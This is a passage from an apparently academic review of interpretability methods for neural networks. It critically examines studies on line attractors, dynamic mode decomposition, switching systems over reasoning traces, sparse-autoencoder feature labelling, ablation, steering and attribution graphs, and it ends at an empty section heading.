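Here $J^{\mathrm{inp}}x$ is the word's immediate effect on the hidden state, $\ell_1$ measures how much of that effect enters the slowest mode, and $r_1$ is the mode's direction. Because $\lambda_1$ is close to 1, an early word counts almost as much as a late one.

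The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, meaning it took that long to shrink to 37% of its strength. The next two had time constants of about 100 tokens. Over an average Yelp review of 175 words, the slowest mode would keep 84% of its strength and the next two would each keep 17%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed only the slowest mode, although they expected the others to contribute.

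Naiman and Azencot trained a 256-unit GRU, another gated recurrent network, on film reviews from IMDB. They then fitted one matrix to its hidden states on 64 test reviews. Four of the matrix's eigenvalues had a magnitude above 0.99.

| Eigenvalue | Half-life in steps | Period in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | about 6,900 | none |
| 0.9965 | 198 | none |
| 0.9942 ± 0.0035i (a pair) | 119 | about 1,785 |

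The first half-life is very uncertain, because an eigenvalue rounded to 0.9999 could be anywhere between 0.99985 and 0.99995, which gives a half-life between 4,600 and 13,900 steps. The period of the complex pair is probably not meaningful, because this mode would have shrunk to 0.3% of its strength by the end of each 1,000-step recorded sequence without completing a cycle.

Naiman and Azencot conclude that the attractor has more dimensions than the earlier study found, but the two studies disagree less than this suggests. The GRU's four slow modes were counted using an eigenvalue cutoff of 0.99, which corresponds to a time constant of 99.5 steps. The LSTM's second and third modes have time constants of about 100 steps, right at that cutoff. The networks were also trained on different data, the LSTM on Yelp reviews and the GRU on IMDB reviews. Both sets of figures are compatible with one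 very slow mode and a few that last for roughly the length of a review.

### What padding does to the eigenvalues

The 64 reviews differed in length, so Naiman and Azencot padded each one with zeros to 1,000 steps. The network receives the same input at every padding step, and its state soon settles. The fit treats all steps equally, so it includes many transitions in which the state barely changes.

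Suppose one coordinate of the state shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each word but stays constant during padding, where the unchanging input holds it in place. If 250 of the 1,000 steps are words and the coordinate has the same average squared size in both parts, the fitted coefficient is

$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.975.$$

The apparent half-life rises from 6.6 steps to 27. Padding therefore biases the fit toward slow modes and could have lengthened all the half-lives in the table. It probably did not create the slowest mode, since the fixed-point search found a similar one without fitting any recorded sequence. But that search used zero input, so it also describes a network that is receiving no new words. Refitting the matrix to the word steps alone would show how long these modes last while the network is receiving words.

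Padding also makes one of the validation results less impressive. Predictions from the fitted matrix gave the same classification as the network's own states on more than 99% of test reviews, and the predicted hidden states had a relative error of 9.5%. But the formula predicts each state from the true state one step earlier, so where the state has settled, copying the previous state would also do very well.

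### Modes for words and phrases

Naiman and Azencot interpreted the modes by measuring the size of the state's projection onto them at each word. The first two modes responded to positive words such as "amazing", and the complex pair responded to negative words such as "mess" and "muddled". They report that this held across the test set, though the word "good" in one positive review produced no visible response.

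They also applied the readout weights to the part of the state in each pair of modes. For all 64 reviews, the first pair gave a score below 0.5 and the second pair a score above 0.5. They take this to confirm that the pairs encode opposite sentiments. However, each pair's score is on the same side of 0.5 for every review, so the side cannot distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. If the pairs encode a review's sentiment, they must do so through their relative strengths.

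An eighth mode responded to "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok". These phrases differ in sentiment, so the mode seems to indicate that one word modifies another, not how the meaning changes. With so many modes, finding one that responds to a few chosen phrases would not be surprising, so this interpretation needs to be tested on phrases chosen beforehand.

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence about context. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) trained a GRU on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The network again had a line attractor with one very slow mode, while separate, faster modes carried the temporary effects of the two words. The task specified how long each effect should last, so the kind of decay to look for was known in advance.

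The line attractor generalizes to tasks with more than two classes. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts text into $N$ classes typically has attractors that form an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three. This makes sense if the network keeps a count for each class and only the differences between the counts matter.

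In a second study, Naiman and Azencot directly compared dynamical and static methods on a recurrent network that reconstructs heartbeats. The network learned from normal beats, and a large reconstruction error marks a beat as abnormal. Four pairs of modes each reproduced a different part of the normal signal, such as its highest peak, while principal components did not isolate these parts. The choice of important parts was partly subjective, because Naiman and Azencot identified them by comparing normal and abnormal signals by eye.

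Their other conclusion from the heartbeat network is less convincing. Normal and abnormal beats overlapped more in a projection onto five leading modes than in a projection onto five principal components or in the original states. They infer that the network represents both kinds of beat as essentially normal. But the original states separate the two kinds better, so the projection discards information that the network has.

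### Topics across layers

Transformer studies along the layer axis have a similar baseline problem. Kayal and Dashti measure variance explained as 1 minus the squared relative error, and on this scale, assuming no change between layers already looks like an excellent model of the network. A layer with the error of 0.245 that comes from copying the previous layer would score 0.94, and one with their matrix's average error of 0.190 would score 0.96.

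They then tested whether the modes contain information about the subject of the text. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, they fitted a separate matrix to 100 questions and took the space spanned by the 50 leading modes. They compared subjects by the angles between these spaces. In Qwen2.5-3B, 72% of subjects had a nearest neighbour in the same broad category, such as humanities or social sciences, compared with 24% expected by chance. Across seven Qwen and Llama models, the figure ranged from 63% to 74%.

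The modes carry topic information, but a static summary of the same activations might carry just as much. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the modes with a topic's mean activation or its principal components. One of their results suggests that the principal components would do about as well. When they used all 100 modes instead of the leading 50, the agreement was still 72%.

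With all 100 modes, the eigenvectors no longer affect the result. In exact DMD, the modes are combinations of the columns of $YV$, where $V$ comes from the singular value decomposition of the activations $X$ and $Y$ holds the same activations one layer later. Different eigenvectors would combine these columns differently, but the 100 modes would still span the same space. The columns of $XV$ point along the leading principal directions of the uncentered activations, and the columns of $YV$ are those directions moved forward by one layer. One layer usually changes an activation only moderately, so the columns of $XV$ and $YV$ should span similar spaces. The topic result therefore seems to depend mostly on where a subject's activations lie, and much less on which directions grow or decay.

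Kayal and Dashti also compared the similarity of the subjects' modes with the similarity in meaning of their names, which they embedded using a separate model. For 75% of subjects, at least one of the three nearest neighbours was the same under both measures, compared with 16% by chance. Kayal and Dashti suggest that where the measures disagreed, the modes group subjects by the kind of computation involved. For example, econometrics and computer security both had machine learning as a close neighbour.

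Some of these disagreements probably come from the subject names. The embedding of "high school geography" was closest to those of high school world history, high school mathematics and high school US history, which suggests that the words "high school" strongly affected the embedding. The modes placed geography near security studies, public relations and sociology, which makes more sense by content. Embedding the questions instead of the names would be a fairer comparison and would show how much of the grouping comes from shared vocabulary.

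### Regimes in written reasoning

Other studies track how activations change from sentence to sentence as a language model writes out its reasoning. Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 reasoning traces from eight models, containing roughly 40,000 transitions between sentences. They reduced the activations to 40 principal components, which captured about half the variance, and removed very small transitions. The errors of a single linear rule fitted to the remaining transitions formed several clusters, and four clusters gave the best balance of fit and complexity under a standard criterion.

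The switching system explained 68% of the variance, against 51% for the single rule. They also report an ablation, in which the full system explained 74% and a version with one regime and the same 40 components explained 58%. The ablation is better controlled, and the gain is similar in both comparisons (17 and 16 percentage points). A system fitted to Llama-2-70B's answers to mathematics problems explained 73% of the variance on that task, 65% on the same model's answers to general-knowledge questions, and 48% on Mistral-7B's answers to the same mathematics problems. The fitted rules thus depend more on the model than on the task.

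The way the method assigns regimes may inflate these figures. Carson and Reisizadeh decide which regime is active using an algorithm that takes in the whole trace, including later states. Suppose a number goes up or down by 1 at every step according to a coin toss. A system with two regimes, "up" and "down", could fit this sequence perfectly if it used the next value to choose each regime, even though nobody could have predicted the changes. A forecast must choose the regime using only the states so far. The paper describes its regime probabilities this way, but its equations for calculating them also use future states.

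Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, used switching systems to compare base models with versions trained for reasoning, across four pairs of models and four benchmarks. They replaced principal components with an encoder trained to give neighbouring sentences similar codes, and chose the number of regimes with the same kind of criterion.

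They consider the pattern of transitions between regimes the clearest difference, and they measure it by its distance from random switching. Reasoning models scored higher in every pair. But this score depends on two simpler quantities, the number of regimes $K$ and the probability $p$ of staying in the current one. If a system that leaves its regime is equally likely to move to any of the others, its distance from random switching is exactly $p - 1/K$. The last column of the table applies this formula to the averages that Harrasse and colleagues report.

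| Model | Regimes in use | Probability of staying | Distance from random | $p - 1/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
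| Qwen 32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ 32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The formula matches every score to within 0.02. These averages therefore give little evidence that reasoning models move between regimes in a more organised way. They show that some reasoning models use more regimes and others stay in a regime for longer. Even the number of regimes is hard to compare, because the criterion tends to favour more regimes when there is more data, and reasoning models usually write longer answers.

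The evidence for the difference in persistence is stronger. With the number of regimes fixed at five, reasoning models were more likely to stay in the same regime in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark tested. This remained true when the encoder no longer learned from neighbouring sentences, so the effect is not just an artifact of that training. It also held on mathematics problems that both versions of a model had solved, where the average stay rose from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

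However, each model processed text it had generated itself. A reasoning model may write several sentences checking one step, so any record of that text would show a long stretch of checking. In the small Qwen reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that another language model labeled as expressing uncertainty and 68% of those it labeled as checking earlier work. That match is informative, but a classifier given only the text might find the same stages. Running both versions of a model on the same traces would distinguish a change in the network from a change in what it writes.

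Harrasse and colleagues compared the switching system's predictions with those of a single linear rule. On two mathematics benchmarks, the switching system explained 3.5 to 11.6 percentage points more of the variance. The gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model in all six pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regimes matter more after reasoning training. When they shuffled the sentences within each trace, the switching system did worse than the linear rule every time. This is reassuring because their regime assignments also use the whole trace, and seeing future states was not enough to produce a gain on shuffled data.

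Shuffling shows that order matters, but it destroys both gradual drift and sudden switches. A more specific control would be to generate artificial traces from the best single linear rule, with realistic noise, and count the regimes the method finds in them. If it often finds four or five, the regimes in real traces may be a convenient way to divide continuous change.

### How language models label features

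A sparse autoencoder can produce many thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic procedure in 2023 for individual neurons. One model receives passages in which the neuron is strongly active and generates a short description. A second model is given only the description and new text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

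Later versions replace this with yes-or-no questions, which take less compute. In *detection*, the judge decides which of several passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the judge gets passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighting matches the feature's activity. Detection tests whether the description fits a passage as a whole, while fuzzing also tests whether it picks out the right words.

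A description can score well and still match its feature poorly. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000. Using the feature's description, the judge accepts 90% of the passages where it is active and 5% of those where it is not. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the judge is right 92.5% of the time. In ordinary text, inactive passages are so much more common that fewer than 2% of the passages the judge accepts would activate the feature. This could happen if the description were "financial news" but the feature responded only to one kind of bond.

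Descriptions based on a feature's strongest activations can also mislead, because the feature may respond to something else when it is weakly active. Sampling test passages from the whole range of activity helps with this problem, but it helps with absorption, where a feature is inactive on some instances of its concept, only if the inactive passages happen to include those instances.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

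In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, features from the random and trained models received similar description scores. The SAEs also had similar reconstruction scores.

A random transformer still receives real text, and each token still has its own starting vector, which the residual stream carries forward. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for the token "London". The description "the word London" would be accurate, and a judge would give it a nearly perfect score. Descriptions that are easy to apply score well, and the simplest features are often the easiest to describe.

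One reply to the result is therefore that features with equal scores may not be equally interesting. Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer transformer included a similar control, and the random version produced many single-token features. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline and also measuring how abstract the features are. A second reply is that in the board-game experiments, SAEs recovered the board state far better from trained networks than from random ones.

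Both replies seem right, but they only narrow the original criticism. A high average description score is weak evidence of what a network has learned, because properties of the input can produce it. The frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are consistent with this, since their descriptions scored almost as well as those of fully trained SAEs. A feature is much better evidence if it tracks something absent from the individual tokens and does not appear in the random network.

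### Why a correlation does not establish use

Even a feature that passes the random-network control may have no effect on the output. Suppose two coordinates of an activation both equal 1 in French text and 0 in all other text, and the next layer uses only the first. A language model would give both the same description, and both would perfectly predict whether the text is French. Deleting the second would not change the output, but recording more activations could not distinguish the two because they are always equal. A mode that predicts the next layer well may also have no effect on the output, since a network can carry information forward without using it.

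Sometimes the weights are enough to establish that a feature affects the output. In the sentiment classifiers, the readout is a single weighted sum of the final hidden state, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed that the line of fixed points runs roughly parallel to the vector of readout weights. Moving the final state along the line must therefore change the sentiment score. This makes the line attractor better evidence about how the network works than a correlation with sentiment alone.

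Many later layers can read an activation from the middle of a transformer and amplify or cancel parts of it. Kayal and Dashti therefore describe their evidence as correlational and do not claim that the model relies on the directions they found. Harrasse and colleagues randomly swapped the regime labels, which made predictions much worse. But the swap changed only which fitted rule their switching system applied at each sentence, not the language model's activations. The result shows that the fitted rules differ from one another, but not whether the model uses the regimes.

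## Experiments that alter activations or inputs

Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by ablating it, adding to an activation (steering), or masking part of the input. Each method can exaggerate or conceal the importance of a part.

### How the edits work

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) studies a direction $d$ in a model's residual stream that separates one language from another. To ablate it, the paper replaces each activation $h$ with

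$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $d$ has length 1. This leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ alone and sets the amount of $d$ to its average. Setting it to zero is often a much larger change. If the projection onto $d$ always lies between 9 and 11, zeroing it moves the activation by about 10, and setting it to the average moves it by at most 1.

The paper steers with $h' = h + \alpha\Delta d$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along $d$. The strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 30, so the largest edit moves an activation by 30 times that distance. Ablation has no strength parameter, which is why *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) prefers it for comparing features from different training runs.

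Ablating an SAE feature needs one more step. The SAE writes $h = \hat{x} + e$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $e$ is the error. If a researcher removes feature $i$ from the reconstruction and passes only the result on, the output changes partly because $e$ is missing. Adding $e$ back gives

$$h' = h - z_i w_i,$$

so the only change is the feature's own contribution.

### How they mislead

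In the earlier French example, two coordinates of an activation equal 1 in French text and 0 elsewhere. Setting the first to zero in French text gives (0, 1), a state that no text produces. The later layers never encountered that state in training, so a change in the output might mean that the network uses the coordinate, or only that it handles unfamiliar states badly.

Masking has the same problem, because a grey square over part of a photograph adds sharp edges. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore blurs the region where a feature is active instead of filling it with one colour, and blurs a random region of the same image for comparison.

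Ablation can exaggerate a feature's importance if features partly cancel. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the activation (2, 0) from two features with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Removing the second feature leaves (1, 1), whose second coordinate is no longer zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in real dictionaries. In each of ten language models, 38 to 106 features, about 1% of the live ones, jointly rebuild the first principal component. These features account for 2 to 66 times their share of the total ablation effect.

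The importance of the first principal component seems to explain little of the damage from removing the top-ranked features. In four of the models, the paper also removed only the part of each top-ranked feature perpendicular to that component, so the SAE still reconstructed the component correctly. On average, this caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The damage could occur because features partly cancel one another, and removing one disrupts that cancellation. If so, ranking features by ablation effect can put the wrong ones at the top.

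Later layers can also hide an effect by compensating for it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2023) maps how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads, which are the parallel units of an attention module, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that had contributed little did part of the copying instead. If a component adds 3 to the score of the right answer and its backups restore 2, ablating the component lowers the score by only 1.

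A weak effect from an SAE feature may also have other causes. Part of the concept may lie in the error $e$, which the edit leaves in place, or in a more specific feature that has absorbed it. The encoder may also fail to activate a feature whose direction is correct. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests for this in a toy model with known features, using *ablation specificity*, the drop in the target feature's output divided by the average movement of all the other features. A value near 1 means that the ablation affected its target no more than the other features. In one of the paper's checks, steering in the wrong direction pushed an output below zero, where the model's final ReLU cut it off, so the measured effect was exactly zero even though the feature was the right one.

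The main danger with steering is applying it too strongly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers models towards obeying the system prompt when the user asks for something else. In one case, strong steering produced an answer in the present tense, as the system prompt required, but distorted its meaning. In another, the answer began with "Hello" as required, but its content got worse. Both answers passed the automatic check, so counting passes alone would miss the damage.

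Controls help separate a real effect from general disturbance. *Steering the Language Axis* compares each push along the language direction with a push of equal length in a random direction, which is almost perpendicular to it. This is a fairly weak control because activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and changes along the rest may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control uses similarly active features from the same dictionary.

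### Ablating Koopman modes

Dhor and Chen ran the most direct test of dynamical modes, on the same name-completion task in GPT-2 small. They used 4,096 prompts built from the original study's 15 templates and edited activations at layer 9 of 12. They measured the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.23 before any edit, which makes the right name about 25 times as likely as the wrong one.

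Removing a lifted mode requires a fitted map back to the residual stream. For the 128 lifted functions used here, the map had a median relative error of 0.231 on held-out activations (about 5% when squared), which is accurate enough for the removal test to be informative. Dhor and Chen then removed the space spanned by the modes that contributed most to the logit difference.

| Directions removed | Principal components | Koopman modes | Random |
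|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 25% | at most 7% |
| 32 | 67% | 41% | at most 7% |

Each percentage is the share of the logit difference that disappeared. Removing eight principal components would leave the right name about 3.6 times as likely as the wrong one, and removing eight modes would leave it about 11 times as likely.

The modes clearly do better than random directions, so they contain something the model uses, but they do worse than plain PCA on this behaviour. The comparison used the same number of directions for each method but did not match the size of the edits. Eight principal components contain more of the activations' variance than any other eight directions, while eight random directions out of 768 contain about 1% of it on average. Some of the ranking may therefore reflect how much of the activation each edit removed. Comparing edits of equal size would show whether it does.

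The modes also did not align with the known circuit. Dhor and Chen chose modes one at a time to cover the directions that each class of attention head writes to, aiming for an alignment of 0.8. For the heads that copy the name, 96 of the 128 modes reached only 0.260, while 96 random directions would give 0.125 (96/768). Two other classes of head reached 0.311 and 0.298. Dhor and Chen acknowledge that three quarters of the modes is not a useful circuit.

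### Predicting later layers

Dhor and Chen suspected that PCA did better because the test involved only a single layer. Principal components describe where activations lie at that layer, whereas modes are supposed to describe what passes from one layer to the next. If so, PCA's advantage should shrink as the target moves further away.

To check, they measured an activation's strengths along $j$ principal components or $j$ modes, then fitted the best linear map from these $j$ numbers to the activation $k$ layers later. They scaled the error so that 0 is the lowest error possible with any $j$ numbers and 1 is the error from random directions. This keeps the gap between PCA and the modes from shrinking merely because distant layers are harder to predict. Averaged over six starting layers and several values of $j$ between 8 and 64, PCA's error was lower by 0.48 when predicting one layer ahead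 and by 0.12 when predicting nine layers ahead.

PCA's lead fell steadily with distance for every starting layer separately, so the changing mix of layers in the averages doesn't explain the decline. The mix changes because, in a model with 12 layers, only the earliest starting points have a target nine layers away.

Dhor and Chen stress that PCA's advantage over modes falls to parity but does not reverse, so they have not shown that modes better describe what the layers carry forward. The non-normality theorem does not predict this decline, since it implies only that the two sets of directions differ. Successful prediction also does not show that the network uses the predicted information, because later layers may carry information that never affects the output.

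Two causal versions of the test did not help. In one, Dhor and Chen removed the directions at the chosen layer and at every later one, so that nothing could carry them forward. With 32 directions, the modes then accounted for 27% of the logit difference and PCA for 34%. When they removed the directions only at the chosen layer, the figures were 34% and 44%, so the more thorough removal oddly had less effect. These single-layer figures are also lower than the 41% and 67% in the main test, and the paper does not explain why. In the other version, they started from earlier layers, and the logit difference vanished whichever directions they removed. Dhor and Chen conclude that 12 layers are too few for this kind of test. A deeper model would be the natural choice for repeating it.

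### Scoring words with DMDIntel

Joshi and colleagues use modes for a different purpose in DMDIntel, which scores words by their influence on a classification. They fine-tuned three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B, on three tasks. *Sentiment* consists of Amazon reviews, *HateXplain* of hateful and normal posts, and *FakeEdit* of real and fake news posts from Reddit. The models reached about 97% accuracy on the first task and 82–86% on the others. The method then works as follows:

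1. Pass the text through the model and record the MLP's output for every token at one layer.
2. Pass the same instructions through without the text, and subtract the resulting vector from every recorded one. This removes what the prompt template contributes.
3. Choose the layer by a rule. From the middle of the network onwards, the recorded vectors become more and more similar to the template vector. The rule picks the layer just before the steepest rise, provided that the average cosine similarity is still below 0.25. It chose layers between 18 and 27.
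4. Apply DMD or higher-order DMD to this one text, and keep the five leading modes.
5. Take the change from the previous token's vector to the current one, project it onto each of the five modes, and add up the sizes of the projections. The sum is the token's score.

These steps don't use the model's answer. Fine-tuning shapes the activations, but once it is finished, DMDIntel would give the same ranking whichever class the researcher wanted to explain. The two established methods in the comparison, *integrated gradients* and *SHAP*, do depend on the answer. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient of the output with respect to each token's vector along a path from a neutral input to the real one. SHAP estimates each token's contribution by averaging over many altered inputs.

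GPT-4.1 produced the reference rankings by listing up to 20 important words for each of 1,000 test texts per dataset. Two human annotators ranked the words in 100 texts from each dataset. They agreed with each other at 0.61–0.72 and with GPT-4.1 at 0.54–0.70, where 1 means identical rankings. The GPT-4.1 rankings are thus about as good as human ones, but they record which words a reader finds important. A fine-tuned model could reach the same answer by relying on other words, and a method that accurately identified those words would then score badly.

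According to the abstract, DMDIntel "by far outperforms" PCA, integrated gradients and SHAP. Each cell of the next table gives the share of GPT-4.1's words that DMDIntel found, followed by the share that PCA found. The PCA version scores tokens the same way but uses five principal components instead of the modes.

| Texts | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.68, 0.66 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.68, 0.65 |
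| Positive reviews | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.75, 0.70 |
| Hateful posts | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.67 |
| Fake news | 0.76, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.68 | 0.74, 0.72 |

DMDIntel wins ten of the twelve comparisons, ties one and loses one, with an average lead of 0.03. Its lead over integrated gradients is larger, between 0.03 and 0.16. "By far" fairly describes some of those leads, but not the lead over PCA. When word order also counts, at least one other method beats DMDIntel in five of the twelve cases.

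Even the lead of 0.03 is slightly inflated, because Joshi and colleagues tried four variants, combining two kinds of DMD with two ways of ranking the modes, and reported the best one for each setting. According to the full results in their appendix, using any one of the four throughout would have beaten PCA by about 0.02 on average. That may still be a real difference, but the paper gives no error bars.

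PCA and DMDIntel may also score alike because they share step 5. A token that changes the vector a lot tends to get a high score whatever the directions are. Ranking tokens by the length of the change alone, without modes or components, would show how much the decomposition adds, but Joshi and colleagues do not report this baseline. They report that their five-mode pipeline takes about 0.3 to 1.7 seconds per text, compared with 6 to 17 seconds for integrated gradients.

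They also measured how well DMD rebuilds the recorded vectors and found relative errors of 6–13%. They take this as evidence that a linear rule approximates the model accurately. But they tested each rule on the same short text they had fitted it to, so a good fit is very weak evidence about the model.

### Masking the chosen words

The masking experiment avoids the problem with GPT-4.1's labels because it tests the fine-tuned model directly. Joshi and colleagues replaced the top-ranked words with blanks and measured how far accuracy fell. A larger drop means the method found words the model's accuracy depended on. Here are the drops in percent for DMDIntel, PCA and integrated gradients, in that order.

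| Texts | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 12.6, 13.7, 12.2 | 10.8, 12.7, 15.8 | 17.8, 19.8, 26.8 |
| Positive reviews | 19.3, 18.7, 15.2 | 25.4, 26.2, 19.1 | 21.7, 20.3, 8.5 |
| Hateful posts | 45.5, 56.9, 50.7 | 44.3, 47.8, 57.0 | 44.5, 51.2, 34.8 |

The paper states that DMDIntel always ranks first or second, but by accuracy it comes last in four of the nine cells and first in two. Averaged over all nine, the drops in accuracy are 26.9 for DMDIntel, 29.7 for PCA and 26.7 for integrated gradients. PCA did best on this test, which measures the classifier's accuracy, while DMDIntel did best on the one that uses GPT-4.1. This may mean that DMDIntel picks words that look important to a reader slightly more often than words the classifier depends on.

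The table of results omits SHAP, as well as FakeEdit, where DMDIntel's lead over PCA had been largest. It also has no baseline of randomly hidden words, so we cannot tell how much accuracy would fall regardless of which words were hidden. Because the experiment hides words and never removes a mode, it tests DMDIntel as a way of choosing words but does not show whether the model uses the modes.

### Ablating dictionary features

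Researchers have ablated SAE features far more often than modes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studied in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. The paper identified features linked to such tasks, then removed them together at the last position of the prompt, adding the reconstruction error back. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by between 4.3 percentage points (with a ReLU SAE) and 82.1 points (with a Matryoshka SAE on a test of logical reasoning).

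The test used only questions that the intact model had answered correctly, so almost any disturbance would lower the score. The experiment therefore included 20 control ablations, each on the same number of similarly active features. The paper concludes that ablating the chosen features lowered the score more than these controls did. Some of the chosen features mattered in several tasks, which suggests that they belong to a general mechanism for learning from examples.

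*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) got a different result with a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Removing the most strongly active features from its recurrent state did no more harm than removing the same number of random features from the same dictionary. The paper concludes that the computation is spread across the state and that the SAE does not isolate it. That may be true, but activation strength is a crude way to choose features, because a strongly active feature may carry information that the current step does not need. The in-context study chose its features by their link to the task, which could explain much of the difference in results.

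The way features are selected can also make a drop in accuracy almost certain. Dokme and Vishwanath removed the 500 video features with the largest weights in a classifier, and without retraining the classifier, its accuracy for one SAE variant fell from 19.3% to 8.5%. Zeroing a linear classifier's most heavily weighted inputs will nearly always lower its accuracy, so the drop mainly confirms how the classifier distributes its weights.

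### Circuits of features

Removing one feature at a time does not reveal how features work together. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues built graphs of features that jointly produce a behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They compared pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, for example a singular and a plural subject. If a feature has strength $z$ on one input and $z'$ on the other, and $m$ measures the model's preference for the right verb, then swapping in the second strength should change $m$ by roughly

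$$(z' - z)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}.$$

A few passes through the model give this estimate for every feature, whereas real interventions would need one run per feature. The approximation is poor where $m$ is strongly nonlinear in $z$, so the circuit still needs checking.

To test the circuit, they ablated everything outside it and measured how much of the behaviour remained. In the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance on agreement, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This is strong evidence that features are a more compact unit than neurons. But the circuits also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, and removing some of these errors badly damaged the behaviour, so part of the computation depended on information the dictionary did not capture.

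They also used features to repair a classifier meant to recognise professions from biographies. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read the descriptions of the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that concerned gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from about 62% to 88%, with no new labels.

Anthropic's *attribution graphs* extend this approach to a commercial model. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and its companion *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, fixed the attention patterns at their values on one prompt, and added the remaining error back as a constant, so that the replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The influence of one feature on another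 is then linear, so they could calculate the whole graph and prune it to the most important parts.

A replacement that exactly matches the original model's output on one prompt can still work differently. Without the error terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore checked their graphs by intervening in the original model. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

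This is better evidence than a single ablation, because the intervention changed the answer in the specific way the graph implied. Disrupting the model might well stop it from outputting Austin, but would be unlikely to make it output Sacramento by accident. However, the published cases are a selection. The team reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs capture only part of what happens in the model. The graphs also don't explain why attention focused on the positions it did.

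### Steering with features

In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a test of methods for making a model talk about a chosen concept. They tested the methods with 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction, and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them made the score zero.

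In AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of about 0.9, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features scored below 0.2. They also did worse than the *difference in means*, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. AxBench took its concepts from existing descriptions of SAE features, which if anything should have helped the SAEs.

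Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied in May 2025 with *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They objected that features are described by the texts that activate them, while steering depends on how they affect the output. A feature that activates on legal language does not necessarily make the model write it. They gave each feature an input score for how well it tracks a pattern in the text, and an output score for whether amplifying it promotes the words that its direction favours. Few features scored high on both. After they discarded features with low output scores, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

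The reply persuasively explains much of the failure, and it fits the other evidence that a feature's activation alone is a poor guide to its use. But SAEs still have limitations as a steering tool. Discarding features leaves some concepts without a feature, which is a problem because AxBench tests steering towards concepts chosen in advance. Prompting is also easier than steering with SAEs, and it performed best in AxBench.

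Bhalla and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that SAEs steer poorly, although the second argues nearly the opposite. They report that their Temporal SAE's high-level features work over a wider range of steering strengths than ordinary features. They compared these features only with other SAEs, so the result does not affect AxBench's main comparison.

### Modes against features

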